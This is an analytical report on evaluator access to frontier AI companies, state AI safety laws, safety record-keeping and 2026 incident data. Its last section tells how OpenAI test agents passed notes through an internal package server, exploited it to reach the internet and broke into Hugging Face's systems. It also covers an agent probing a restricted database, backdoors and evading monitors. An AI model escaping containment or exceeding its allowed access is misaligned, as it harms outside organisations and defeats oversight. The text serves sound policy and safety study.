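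In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. Wider membership would protect more people, but each new member could also leak a jailbreak, and members may share less with a company they don't trust. The Forum could give non-members a description of a flaw and a way to test for it, and keep the working prompts for companies that accept the use limits.

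Developers that publish their models' weights are a harder case because they can fix the next version, but not the copies people have already downloaded. An early warning is most useful to them before release.

### Levels of access for evaluators

Outside evaluators have less to gain commercially from a developer's secrets than competitors do, so developers can show evaluators more. The amount they shared varied widely. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that developers had given it some non-public access and computing credits but that it had no formal arrangements with them. By October 2025, Anthropic was letting METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage its work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

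*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make such arrangements easier to compare. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The paper discusses safeguards mostly by type of access, so the levels they are assigned to in the last row are partly inferred.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
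|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Read its answers and reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch filters off | Train it on the evaluator's data, see the probability of each word and the filters' responses | Read and change its internal activity, change its training objective, test the filters separately |
| Information | Instructions given to the model, dangerous topics in its training data, safeguards and their performance | Settings and tools used when the model is in service | Detailed contents of the training data, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
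| Internal results | Statements about what the company's own tests found | Detailed description of the test methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Main added danger | Misuse of a model without safeguards | Clues to the model's size and design | Reconstruction of parts of the model, leaks of attack prompts |
| Safeguards | Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs | Remote access that keeps the weights on the company's servers | On-site work, monitored document rooms, staff screening |

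AL1 would have exposed the problem in the biology test described earlier, where the model refused the leaked questions. An evaluator could have put the same questions to a version of the model that had no refusal training.

AL2 can make the results more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 percent of the time. An evaluator who asks 25 times will get an estimate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 25), or about 9 percentage points. If the model answers directly with a single letter, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 30 percent without asking repeatedly. This works less well when the model reasons at length first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it produces. This access also creates a security risk, because a skilled outsider can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

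AL3 gives evaluators a chance to find behaviour that their questions don't trigger. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden response to one particular phrase. An evaluator who could only ask questions would have to guess the phrase, even with plenty of time and a full description of the training data. Examining the model's internal activity would give the evaluator a better chance of noticing the backdoor.

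Time is often the scarcest resource for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run existing tests, but they can rarely design a new one or find out why an old one failed.

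The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but they do not determine what access a given evaluation needs. The paper relied on public information, so companies may have privately given evaluators more access than it records. It describes AL2 as clearly feasible for the companies and reports finding no case of outside evaluators using AL3-style access to a closed model. It also claims that the levels match the standards in the EU code, but describes this as an interpretation.

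### Testing by governments

Governments have been among the better-informed outside testers. In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to their major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar working relationships with both. Charnock and colleagues report that the two companies have given both institutes several versions of their filters, with information about the filters' design, known weaknesses, content rules and scores.

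This is close to AL2 for safeguards, and it is sensible for developers to share generously here. Testers who know a filter's design can focus on its likely weak points instead of working out how it works. Government staff can also have security clearance and may know of threats that a company does not. But the agreements are voluntary, and the US government's reaction to the Fable 5 jailbreak gives companies a reason to worry about what officials might do with a finding. The institutes also can't replace public evaluators, because a government may keep a result secret for reasons unrelated to the developer.

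### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, saying evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

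Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

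OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot, which is on the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they behave as their developers intend) and on the company's safeguards and monitoring.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with broad access; METR publishes its results |
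| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
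| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a part of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire's work seems closer to AL3 than anything Charnock and colleagues had found in January, but it is partly a research service, because its main audience is OpenAI's staff.

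OpenAI's pilot is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

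Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil the promise. This seems right, because an employee can usually ask any colleague a question and pursue whatever the answer raises, while Apollo can investigate only agreed claims about particular models and periods.

The criticism about Slack is harder to address. An evaluator would expect staff messages to contain doubts that never reached a formal report, like those in the memos about Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident. But the hacker who broke into OpenAI's systems in 2023 found details of its technology in such messages. OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels that deal with safety and incidents, and log each search.

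A narrow scope also has advantages for a small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's broad access at Anthropic makes this a serious concern. Apollo has the same number of people but only four questions to answer, so it may answer them more thoroughly, but it is less likely to find a problem nobody asked about. In either case, an evaluator needs some time to follow its own leads.

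### What the companies had promised in writing

The pledges went further than the companies' published policies had a year earlier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria and another for governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

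One criterion concerned sharing information with other companies and governments. Anthropic and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent because they specified what they would share and with whom. Amazon scored 75 percent, Google DeepMind 50 percent and OpenAI 10 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less.

These figures measure written promises rather than actual sharing. OpenAI had signed the same Forum agreement as Anthropic and given government testers similar information about its safeguards, but its framework said little about either. G42's score also calls for some caution because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework on which its score was based.

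All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The October arrangement between Anthropic and METR is a clear improvement, and so are OpenAI's terms with Apollo, though they leave OpenAI more control. However, both are agreements with particular evaluators. A company could decline to renew them without changing its framework, whereas it can't simply end an audit required by statute.

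### Who decides what evaluators publish

Reuters reports that Anthropic had wanted control over what evaluators published but became more open as the talks went on. It now plans three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information and they can publicly dispute the redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

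Requiring approval is defensible for a draft that might contain instructions for making a weapon, but much less so for an evaluator's conclusion. If SecureBio found Anthropic's biological risk assessment too optimistic, Anthropic could in principle keep that opinion from the public, even though publishing it would create no risk of misuse. A right to redact hazardous details would be enough.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove something simply because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain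 publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This helps readers distinguish a reassuring result from one that Apollo could not properly check.

OpenAI has the most control over whether Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks during training. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It is fair if Apollo can get the logs, but without them OpenAI would decide whether the public hears about its own failure.

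The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, quick publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Private interviews would help in the engineer's case, because an employee is more likely to mention a failure if the company doesn't know who is talking.

Evaluators sometimes need information that a company protects as intellectual property. Apollo's tasks include judging whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt at subversion. This may depend on the model's architecture, since a model that does more of its reasoning internally leaves less text for a monitor to read. A company that keeps the architecture secret could at least give the evaluator a signed statement on whether the model does more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI once gave METR a similar assurance that METR's findings did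 not contradict OpenAI's own.

### Conflicts of interest and security

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so evaluators may hesitate to publish something that would end their access. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed.

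These rules address the obvious conflicts but not evaluators' wish for future work. Apollo had already helped OpenAI test its training against scheming, so it knows the subject well but may be judging methods it helped to improve. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of independence, but a company that a developer might buy has an unusual interest in that developer's good opinion. It would be better if a body that the developers did not control chose the evaluators for the most important assessments and paid them from a common fund.

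Evaluators also add to the risk of theft, mainly because they may see material from several teams that the company otherwise keeps apart. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could unintentionally carry know-how from one to the other. Charnock and colleagues warn about this kind of transfer. As a simple precaution, METR could use different people at each company, but it would then find it harder to notice that one company had withheld a flaw that the other needed to know about. To reduce this problem, its senior staff could compare the two teams' general conclusions without seeing the code or training methods.

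Other precautions are standard for visiting auditors, such as accounts that expire, access only to what the work requires, and a log of every file opened. Using computers issued by Anthropic also helps, because its security staff can monitor them. Evaluators can also make a company more secure. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

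## Legal duties to record, keep and report, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety documents, report serious incidents and keep some of the information they omit from the published versions. These duties apply even if the information has no commercial value. However, they mostly cover a developer's conclusions about risk, and little of the evidence and experience behind those conclusions.

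### A proposal from 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier and longer list of what developers should report. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a company that would have to follow the proposal. The paper sorts the information into three categories according to who should receive it.

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
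|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data, computing power, training methods, current and planned uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, staff vetting, cases where procedures failed or nobody adopted them | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

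This division is meant to keep commercial secrets from competitors. A report of a dangerous incident, for example, would describe what happened but omit the model's architecture and training data. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some information is hard to classify. A new way of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful, so it could belong in the first category or the third.

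Only developers that contribute information would receive any. This gives companies a reason to join and stops them from taking lessons without offering their own, a problem that makes competitors share too little. But a small developer with no red team would have little to contribute and might need the warnings most. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Competitors and outside experts could receive anonymous versions of embarrassing reports, though readers may recognise a company from the tests it ran.

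The appendices are more specific. For biology, they call for details of the testing team's size and skills, and of the tools and extra training it used, which would show how hard the testers tried. For cybersecurity, they call for complete reports of any leak of model weights or unauthorised access to them, even if no one was harmed. The state laws include neither requirement.

Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose test results might discourage developers from testing rigorously. They proposed legal safe harbours, which would protect a company from liability arising from what it reported. They also said that a government body receiving the reports would need good information security, technical competence, the power to act and independence. They expected governments to need a lot of time and new staff to meet these conditions.

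A federal executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States later used the same threshold.

### Three state laws on one pattern

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same regulatory template.

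The table compares California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at its universities | The same thresholds |
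| What the developer must produce | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use | The same | The same, plus an annual independent audit |
| How long it must keep records | Information redacted from published documents: 5 years | The same | The same; unredacted audit report: while a model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
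| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass incident reports to other authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass reports to other government bodies | State emergency agency and attorney general, who may pass incident reports to other authorities |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | The same | The same |
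| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The safety framework must explain how the developer handles ten matters, such as setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors, securing unreleased weights and responding to incidents. New York requires the explanation to be "in detail". But according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, but it could comply while using a poor method.

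A developer must also follow whatever framework it publishes. In New York and Illinois, breaking it can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is a gain, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can avoid nearly all risk of a violation by writing "we retain records as appropriate" instead of "we keep all test transcripts for ten years."

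All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or unauthorised access to weights that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident if nobody had yet been hurt. A safeguard failure like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the company found no clearly concerning misuse, would not be one either.

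The deadlines differ more than the definitions. Suppose a developer learns of a qualifying incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 May 2028, and nobody is in immediate danger. New York and Illinois would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but California would allow until 16 May. The developer could send the basic facts to all three states by the Thursday deadline and amend its report later, as each law permits. This partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about reporting before anyone knows the cause. The initial report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a brief description. In California and New York, it must also state whether the event involved internal use.

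The EU's AI Act is similar to the state laws but broader, and developers of general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the code requires developers to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to provide information about their internal governance. Their reports on each model must also describe how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models. The model reports required by the state laws can include less about internal use, since they need to cover only the intended uses and a summary of the risks.

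### Federal law and enforcement

At the end of 2026, California's law was in force, but New York's and Illinois's were not. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the state laws an emerging patchwork. A developer working in all three states can use much of the same paperwork for each, but the laws require it to report to three recipients, meet two different incident deadlines and, in Illinois, work with an auditor.

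Each law lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict and the state has designated it. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if that rule also required comparable independent audits.

Congress could go further and override the state laws. Proposals to do so, including the House draft of June 2026, were still unsettled, so a company planning its records for 2027 had to assume the state duties would apply. When he signed SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

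### What a developer may throw away

The five-year retention rule applies only to information that a developer has redacted from a document it published under the law. If a developer never put its test transcripts in that document, it has not redacted them, so the rule does not require it to keep them. The rule would not have prevented Anthropic from deleting the contractor conversations that it later searched for misuse.

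None of the laws specifies when the five years begin. A cautious developer would count from publication, so if it published a document with a redacted passage in April 2028, it would keep the original passage until at least April 2033. The Illinois rule for audit reports is better suited to models that stay in use for a long time. If a developer withdrew its only frontier model in April 2030, it would have to keep the unredacted report until April 2035, five years after the model was last available outside the company.

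California and New York receive incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, but they do not routinely receive the unredacted framework or model report. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Their agencies will instead publish anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because few developers are above the revenue threshold, an agency may have to leave out a lot of information to avoid identifying a company.

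### Models that developers use themselves

AI models do some of their most consequential work before the public knows they exist. Charnock and colleagues consider models that perform privileged tasks inside a developer, such as doing AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core systems. They include models that are also sold to the public, because the danger comes from the task. A misaligned or compromised model could put a hidden flaw in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data.

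The state laws require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but do not specify what the summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose about 15 questions in four groups, and discuss which answers the public could safely see and which should go only to regulators or trusted third parties.

| Group | Suitable for the public | Restricted |
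|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broad differences from public models, benchmark scores | Detailed allocation of computing power; a new model's relation to older ones, until a short delay has passed |
| Usage | General kinds of task, share of changes that experts review | Which parts of training the model works on, details of its autonomy |
| Safety measures | General description of monitoring, alignment methods | Design of particular monitors and filters |
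| Governance | Prohibited uses, behaviour the company watches for and its planned response | Which employees can use the model, details of audits |

The authors would restrict details of how developers use computing power, partly because a company that saw a competitor move resources to automated research might hurry to do the same. They still want outsiders to see a rough version, since a sharp rise in internal use can show how fast a developer is automating its research. They would treat information about safeguards similarly, because a developer can explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing much to an attacker, but the exact settings of a monitor might help someone, or the model itself, avoid it.

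A developer that can't answer everything would start with four items: the behaviour it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from its public models', what safety measures it has, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last figure is useful but easy to misread. If engineers and models make 2,000 changes in a month and experts review 98 percent, 40 go unreviewed. All 40 could be corrections to comments in the code, or one could affect how the company filters its training data. Readers would need to know how the developer chooses which changes to leave unreviewed.

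Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. A fixed schedule suits models used internally because they may have no launch date to tie a report to. Charnock and colleagues also warn that some companies may justify their own rules by pointing to competitors with weaker ones, and that having to publish bad findings could discourage a developer from looking for them.

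They acknowledge that such reports are hard to verify from outside, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written report could later be used against them. This seems optimistic when the developer also holds the evidence and the laws let it discard most of that evidence. An independent assessment is better, and they cite one in which METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

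### A register for one release

To keep safety-relevant knowledge that these laws don't cover, a developer could start with a register, a list of such knowledge behind one model. Suppose a company subject to all three laws releases a model on 3 April 2028. Its assessment concludes that the model's biological abilities don't call for the strongest safeguards. During testing, one evaluator discovered that dividing a task into stages raised the model's score from 31 to 44 percent.

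The team first tried to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This worked in English but failed in several other languages, so the team dropped it and relied on a filter. The filter still misses some requests with misspelt technical terms, and a fix is due in June. In February, during ordinary internal work, an AI agent tried to open a restricted database it did not need, and failed only because its password had expired.

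For each item, the first part of the register answers the four questions about loss, leaks, alteration and withholding, and compares the item with the state laws.

| Item | If lost | If leaked | If altered | If withheld | Required by the laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment | Nobody can explain the release decision | May reveal weak safeguards | The model looks safer than it is | Outsiders can't check the decision | In part: a published summary |
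| Test questions and transcripts | Staff can't recheck the score | Contamination, and perhaps hazardous answers | The score is wrong | Reviewers must trust the score | No |
| Staged-task method and the skill to use it | The next test understates the danger | Helps people misuse the model | Later testers use a weaker version | Reviewers can't judge a low score | No |
| Failed refusal training | Another team tries it again | Little harm | It appears to work in every language | Other developers rely on it | No |
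| Unfixed gap in the filter | The gap stays open | Attackers use misspellings | The repair misses some terms | Evaluators overrate the filter | No |
| Agent's attempt on the database | Nobody connects it with later attempts | Little harm once access is secure | It looks like a typing error | Other teams leave similar access open | No |
| Risk assessment for internal use | Staff repeat old assumptions | May show how to avoid monitoring | Agents get too much freedom | Regulators miss a growing risk | In part: a summary to the states |
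| Text redacted from published documents | Nobody can check the redactions | Depends on the passage | A redaction looks justified | Evaluators miss the evidence | Yes: kept for five years |
| Training method | Staff can't explain some of the model's faults | A capable thief builds a similar model sooner | The next model inherits an error | Evaluators may misread a test | No |

Someone also has to look after each item, so the second part names an owner and sets out storage, access and review.

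| Item | Owner | Where it is kept | Who has access | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment | Head of risk assessment | Safety archive, locked after approval | Safety staff, board, auditor | July 2028, or after a major model update |
| Test questions and transcripts | Biology testing lead | Isolated test server | Testers and two outside biologists | Before anyone reuses the test |
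| Staged-task method | The evaluator who found it, with a deputy | Restricted notes on the test server | Biology testers and outside evaluators | May 2028, by a trial run |
| Failed refusal training | Alignment research lead | Internal research library | Research and safety staff | Yearly |
| Unfixed gap in the filter | Safeguards lead | Restricted fault list | Repair team, incident staff, selected evaluators | Weekly until the repair |
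| Agent's attempt on the database | Incident manager | Log that staff can add to but not rewrite | Safety and security staff | Monthly, with similar events |
| Risk assessment for internal use | Head of internal safety | Safety archive | Safety leaders, relevant engineers, auditor | Every 90 days |
| Redacted text | Company lawyer and a safety reviewer | With the original document | Lawyers, safety leaders, auditor | When the reason for secrecy may have ended |
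| Training method | Training research lead | Its own compartment | Its developers and one safety reviewer | Before the next training run |

The laws' recording and reporting duties at least partly cover three of the nine items. The Illinois auditor could ask for more, because the law grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the law does not require the developer to keep the transcripts or write up the failed training, so those records may not exist.

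The evaluator's method is the easiest item to lose. The company might publish the score of 44 percent without explaining how the evaluator obtained it. If the evaluator left and the next team tested a new model in the old way, a score of 35 percent would look like a fall of nine points, when it would actually be a rise of four over the 31 percent the first model scored under the same conditions. The new model could therefore get weaker safeguards than it needed.

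Notes would reduce this risk but wouldn't show that anyone else could do the work. In May, the deputy should run the test on the released model without help and see whether the score comes close to 44 percent. If it doesn't, the evaluator can still explain what the notes left out. This is a more direct check than the nuclear industry's count of completed retention plans.

Under the state laws, the agent's attempt on the database is probably too minor to report, because it hurt nobody and involved no deception. If the agent had disguised its purpose to get past a monitor, the company would have to consider whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company would make that first judgement itself, without a regulator's oversight. The register can't remove this conflict of interest, but it would let an auditor or a later safety team find the event and disagree with the company's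 judgement. Recording the cause in the same form each time would also help reveal patterns, since five similar attempts in a year suggest that agents have too much access, even if one expired password is luck.

The filter entry should change most often. In April, only people working on or testing the repair need the misspellings. After June, the safety team could share the list with other developers and publish the general lesson.

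The register could be useful to a thief, since it shows where all the sensitive records are. It should therefore work as an index that lists a neutral title, an owner and a reference number for each item, with the contents stored elsewhere. Safety staff should be able to see that an entry exists even if they can't open it, so that they know what to ask for.

### The burden of keeping more

If each owner spent two hours a quarter on each item, this register would take 72 hours a year. A real release could easily have 300 items, which would take 2,400 hours, more than one full-time job. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford that, but the work would still take time from people who could be testing models. It makes sense to review high-risk items often and leave a failed experiment in the library for a year without review.

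Charnock and colleagues did not calculate what their proposed disclosures would cost. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could draw on assessments it already prepares for regulators. Their expectation is plausible for summaries, but keeping transcripts, intermediate versions and other raw evidence has continuing costs for storage, security and privacy. A developer could shorten or delete harmless conversations after a set time while keeping those that informed a release decision or an incident review.

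Companies may worry more about the legal risk of keeping records than about the time it takes. A written list of failed safeguards would be useful to anyone suing the company, so its lawyers might advise staff to write less down. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption does not protect a company's own files in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues' safe harbour could help if it covered honest records of near misses and failed methods, as the US aviation system does for many pilots' reports. The safe harbour should not cover the underlying harm, or a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous release by describing it carefully afterwards.

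A developer could make the register binding by including it in its published framework. It would then break the law if it stopped keeping the register. But the penalties make this commitment unattractive to a company whose competitors have promised less. A fairer approach would be for legislators to require every large developer to keep an index of certain records, including failed safety methods and near misses, without publishing the contents. An auditor could check the index and ask to see a sample of the records.

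### Redactions that hide the finding

All three laws allow only redactions that are "necessary" for one of the permitted reasons, and the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons permit. Trade secrecy is one of the reasons, and the developer makes the first judgment about what is necessary. Commercial value can therefore determine what readers see in the published documents, even though it does not determine which documents a company must publish.

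Suppose the company writes in its draft model report: "Three of our nine safeguards failed a stress test. We have fixed one. The filter misses misspelt terms, and our monitor stops recording after a restart." In April, a careful redaction would remove only the last sentence. Readers would know that two safeguards still had faults, but attackers would not learn what the faults were. A broader redaction would replace the whole paragraph with a note that it concerned cybersecurity. The company could defend that too easily, because few outsiders would know that two of the removed sentences were harmless.

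The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company removed the paragraph but kept a claim that its safeguards had performed well, it could violate that rule. A regulator would first need some reason to suspect a violation, perhaps a report from an employee with whistleblower protection.

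Illinois has the strongest check because its auditor sees the unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid copies or notes. These restrictions are reasonable for attack prompts that work, but an auditor who couldn't take notes on a long risk assessment would struggle to compare it with the public version.

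The audit covers the framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate part of the law, so the auditor would examine it mainly by checking the developer's own promises about handling incidents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask for access, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. Another provision refers to unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the law gives officials no clear right to demand one.

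If the auditor found that the developer had no good reason to remove the paragraph about failed safeguards, the developer could therefore redact part of that finding too. A better rule would let the developer remove the technical details of the two faults but not the auditor's opinion that a redaction was unnecessary. It would also give a few cleared officials the full report whenever the auditor and the developer disagreed.

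## Incident data and the agent breaches of 2026

The state laws leave each developer to judge whether an event is serious enough to report, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence. This mattered in 2026, when AI agents from more than one developer got out of the systems that should have contained them and entered real organisations' computers without permission. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Outsiders' understanding of the breaches depended on the incident data, meaning the logs of what the agents did and the later record of who noticed, what had gone wrong and what the developer changed.

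### From the first note to the public notice

OpenAI tests its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes, computer environments that should have no open route to the internet. Agents in them could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI's technical report says that on 12 May 2026 an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and wrote their own, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the server as a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

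A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity made the server fail, and the next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response were not yet aware of the message board, although responders had identified it in June.

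Agents started a new board on 8 July. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in the platform's software to enter its production systems, where they copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

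OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the source within a day of comparing it. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

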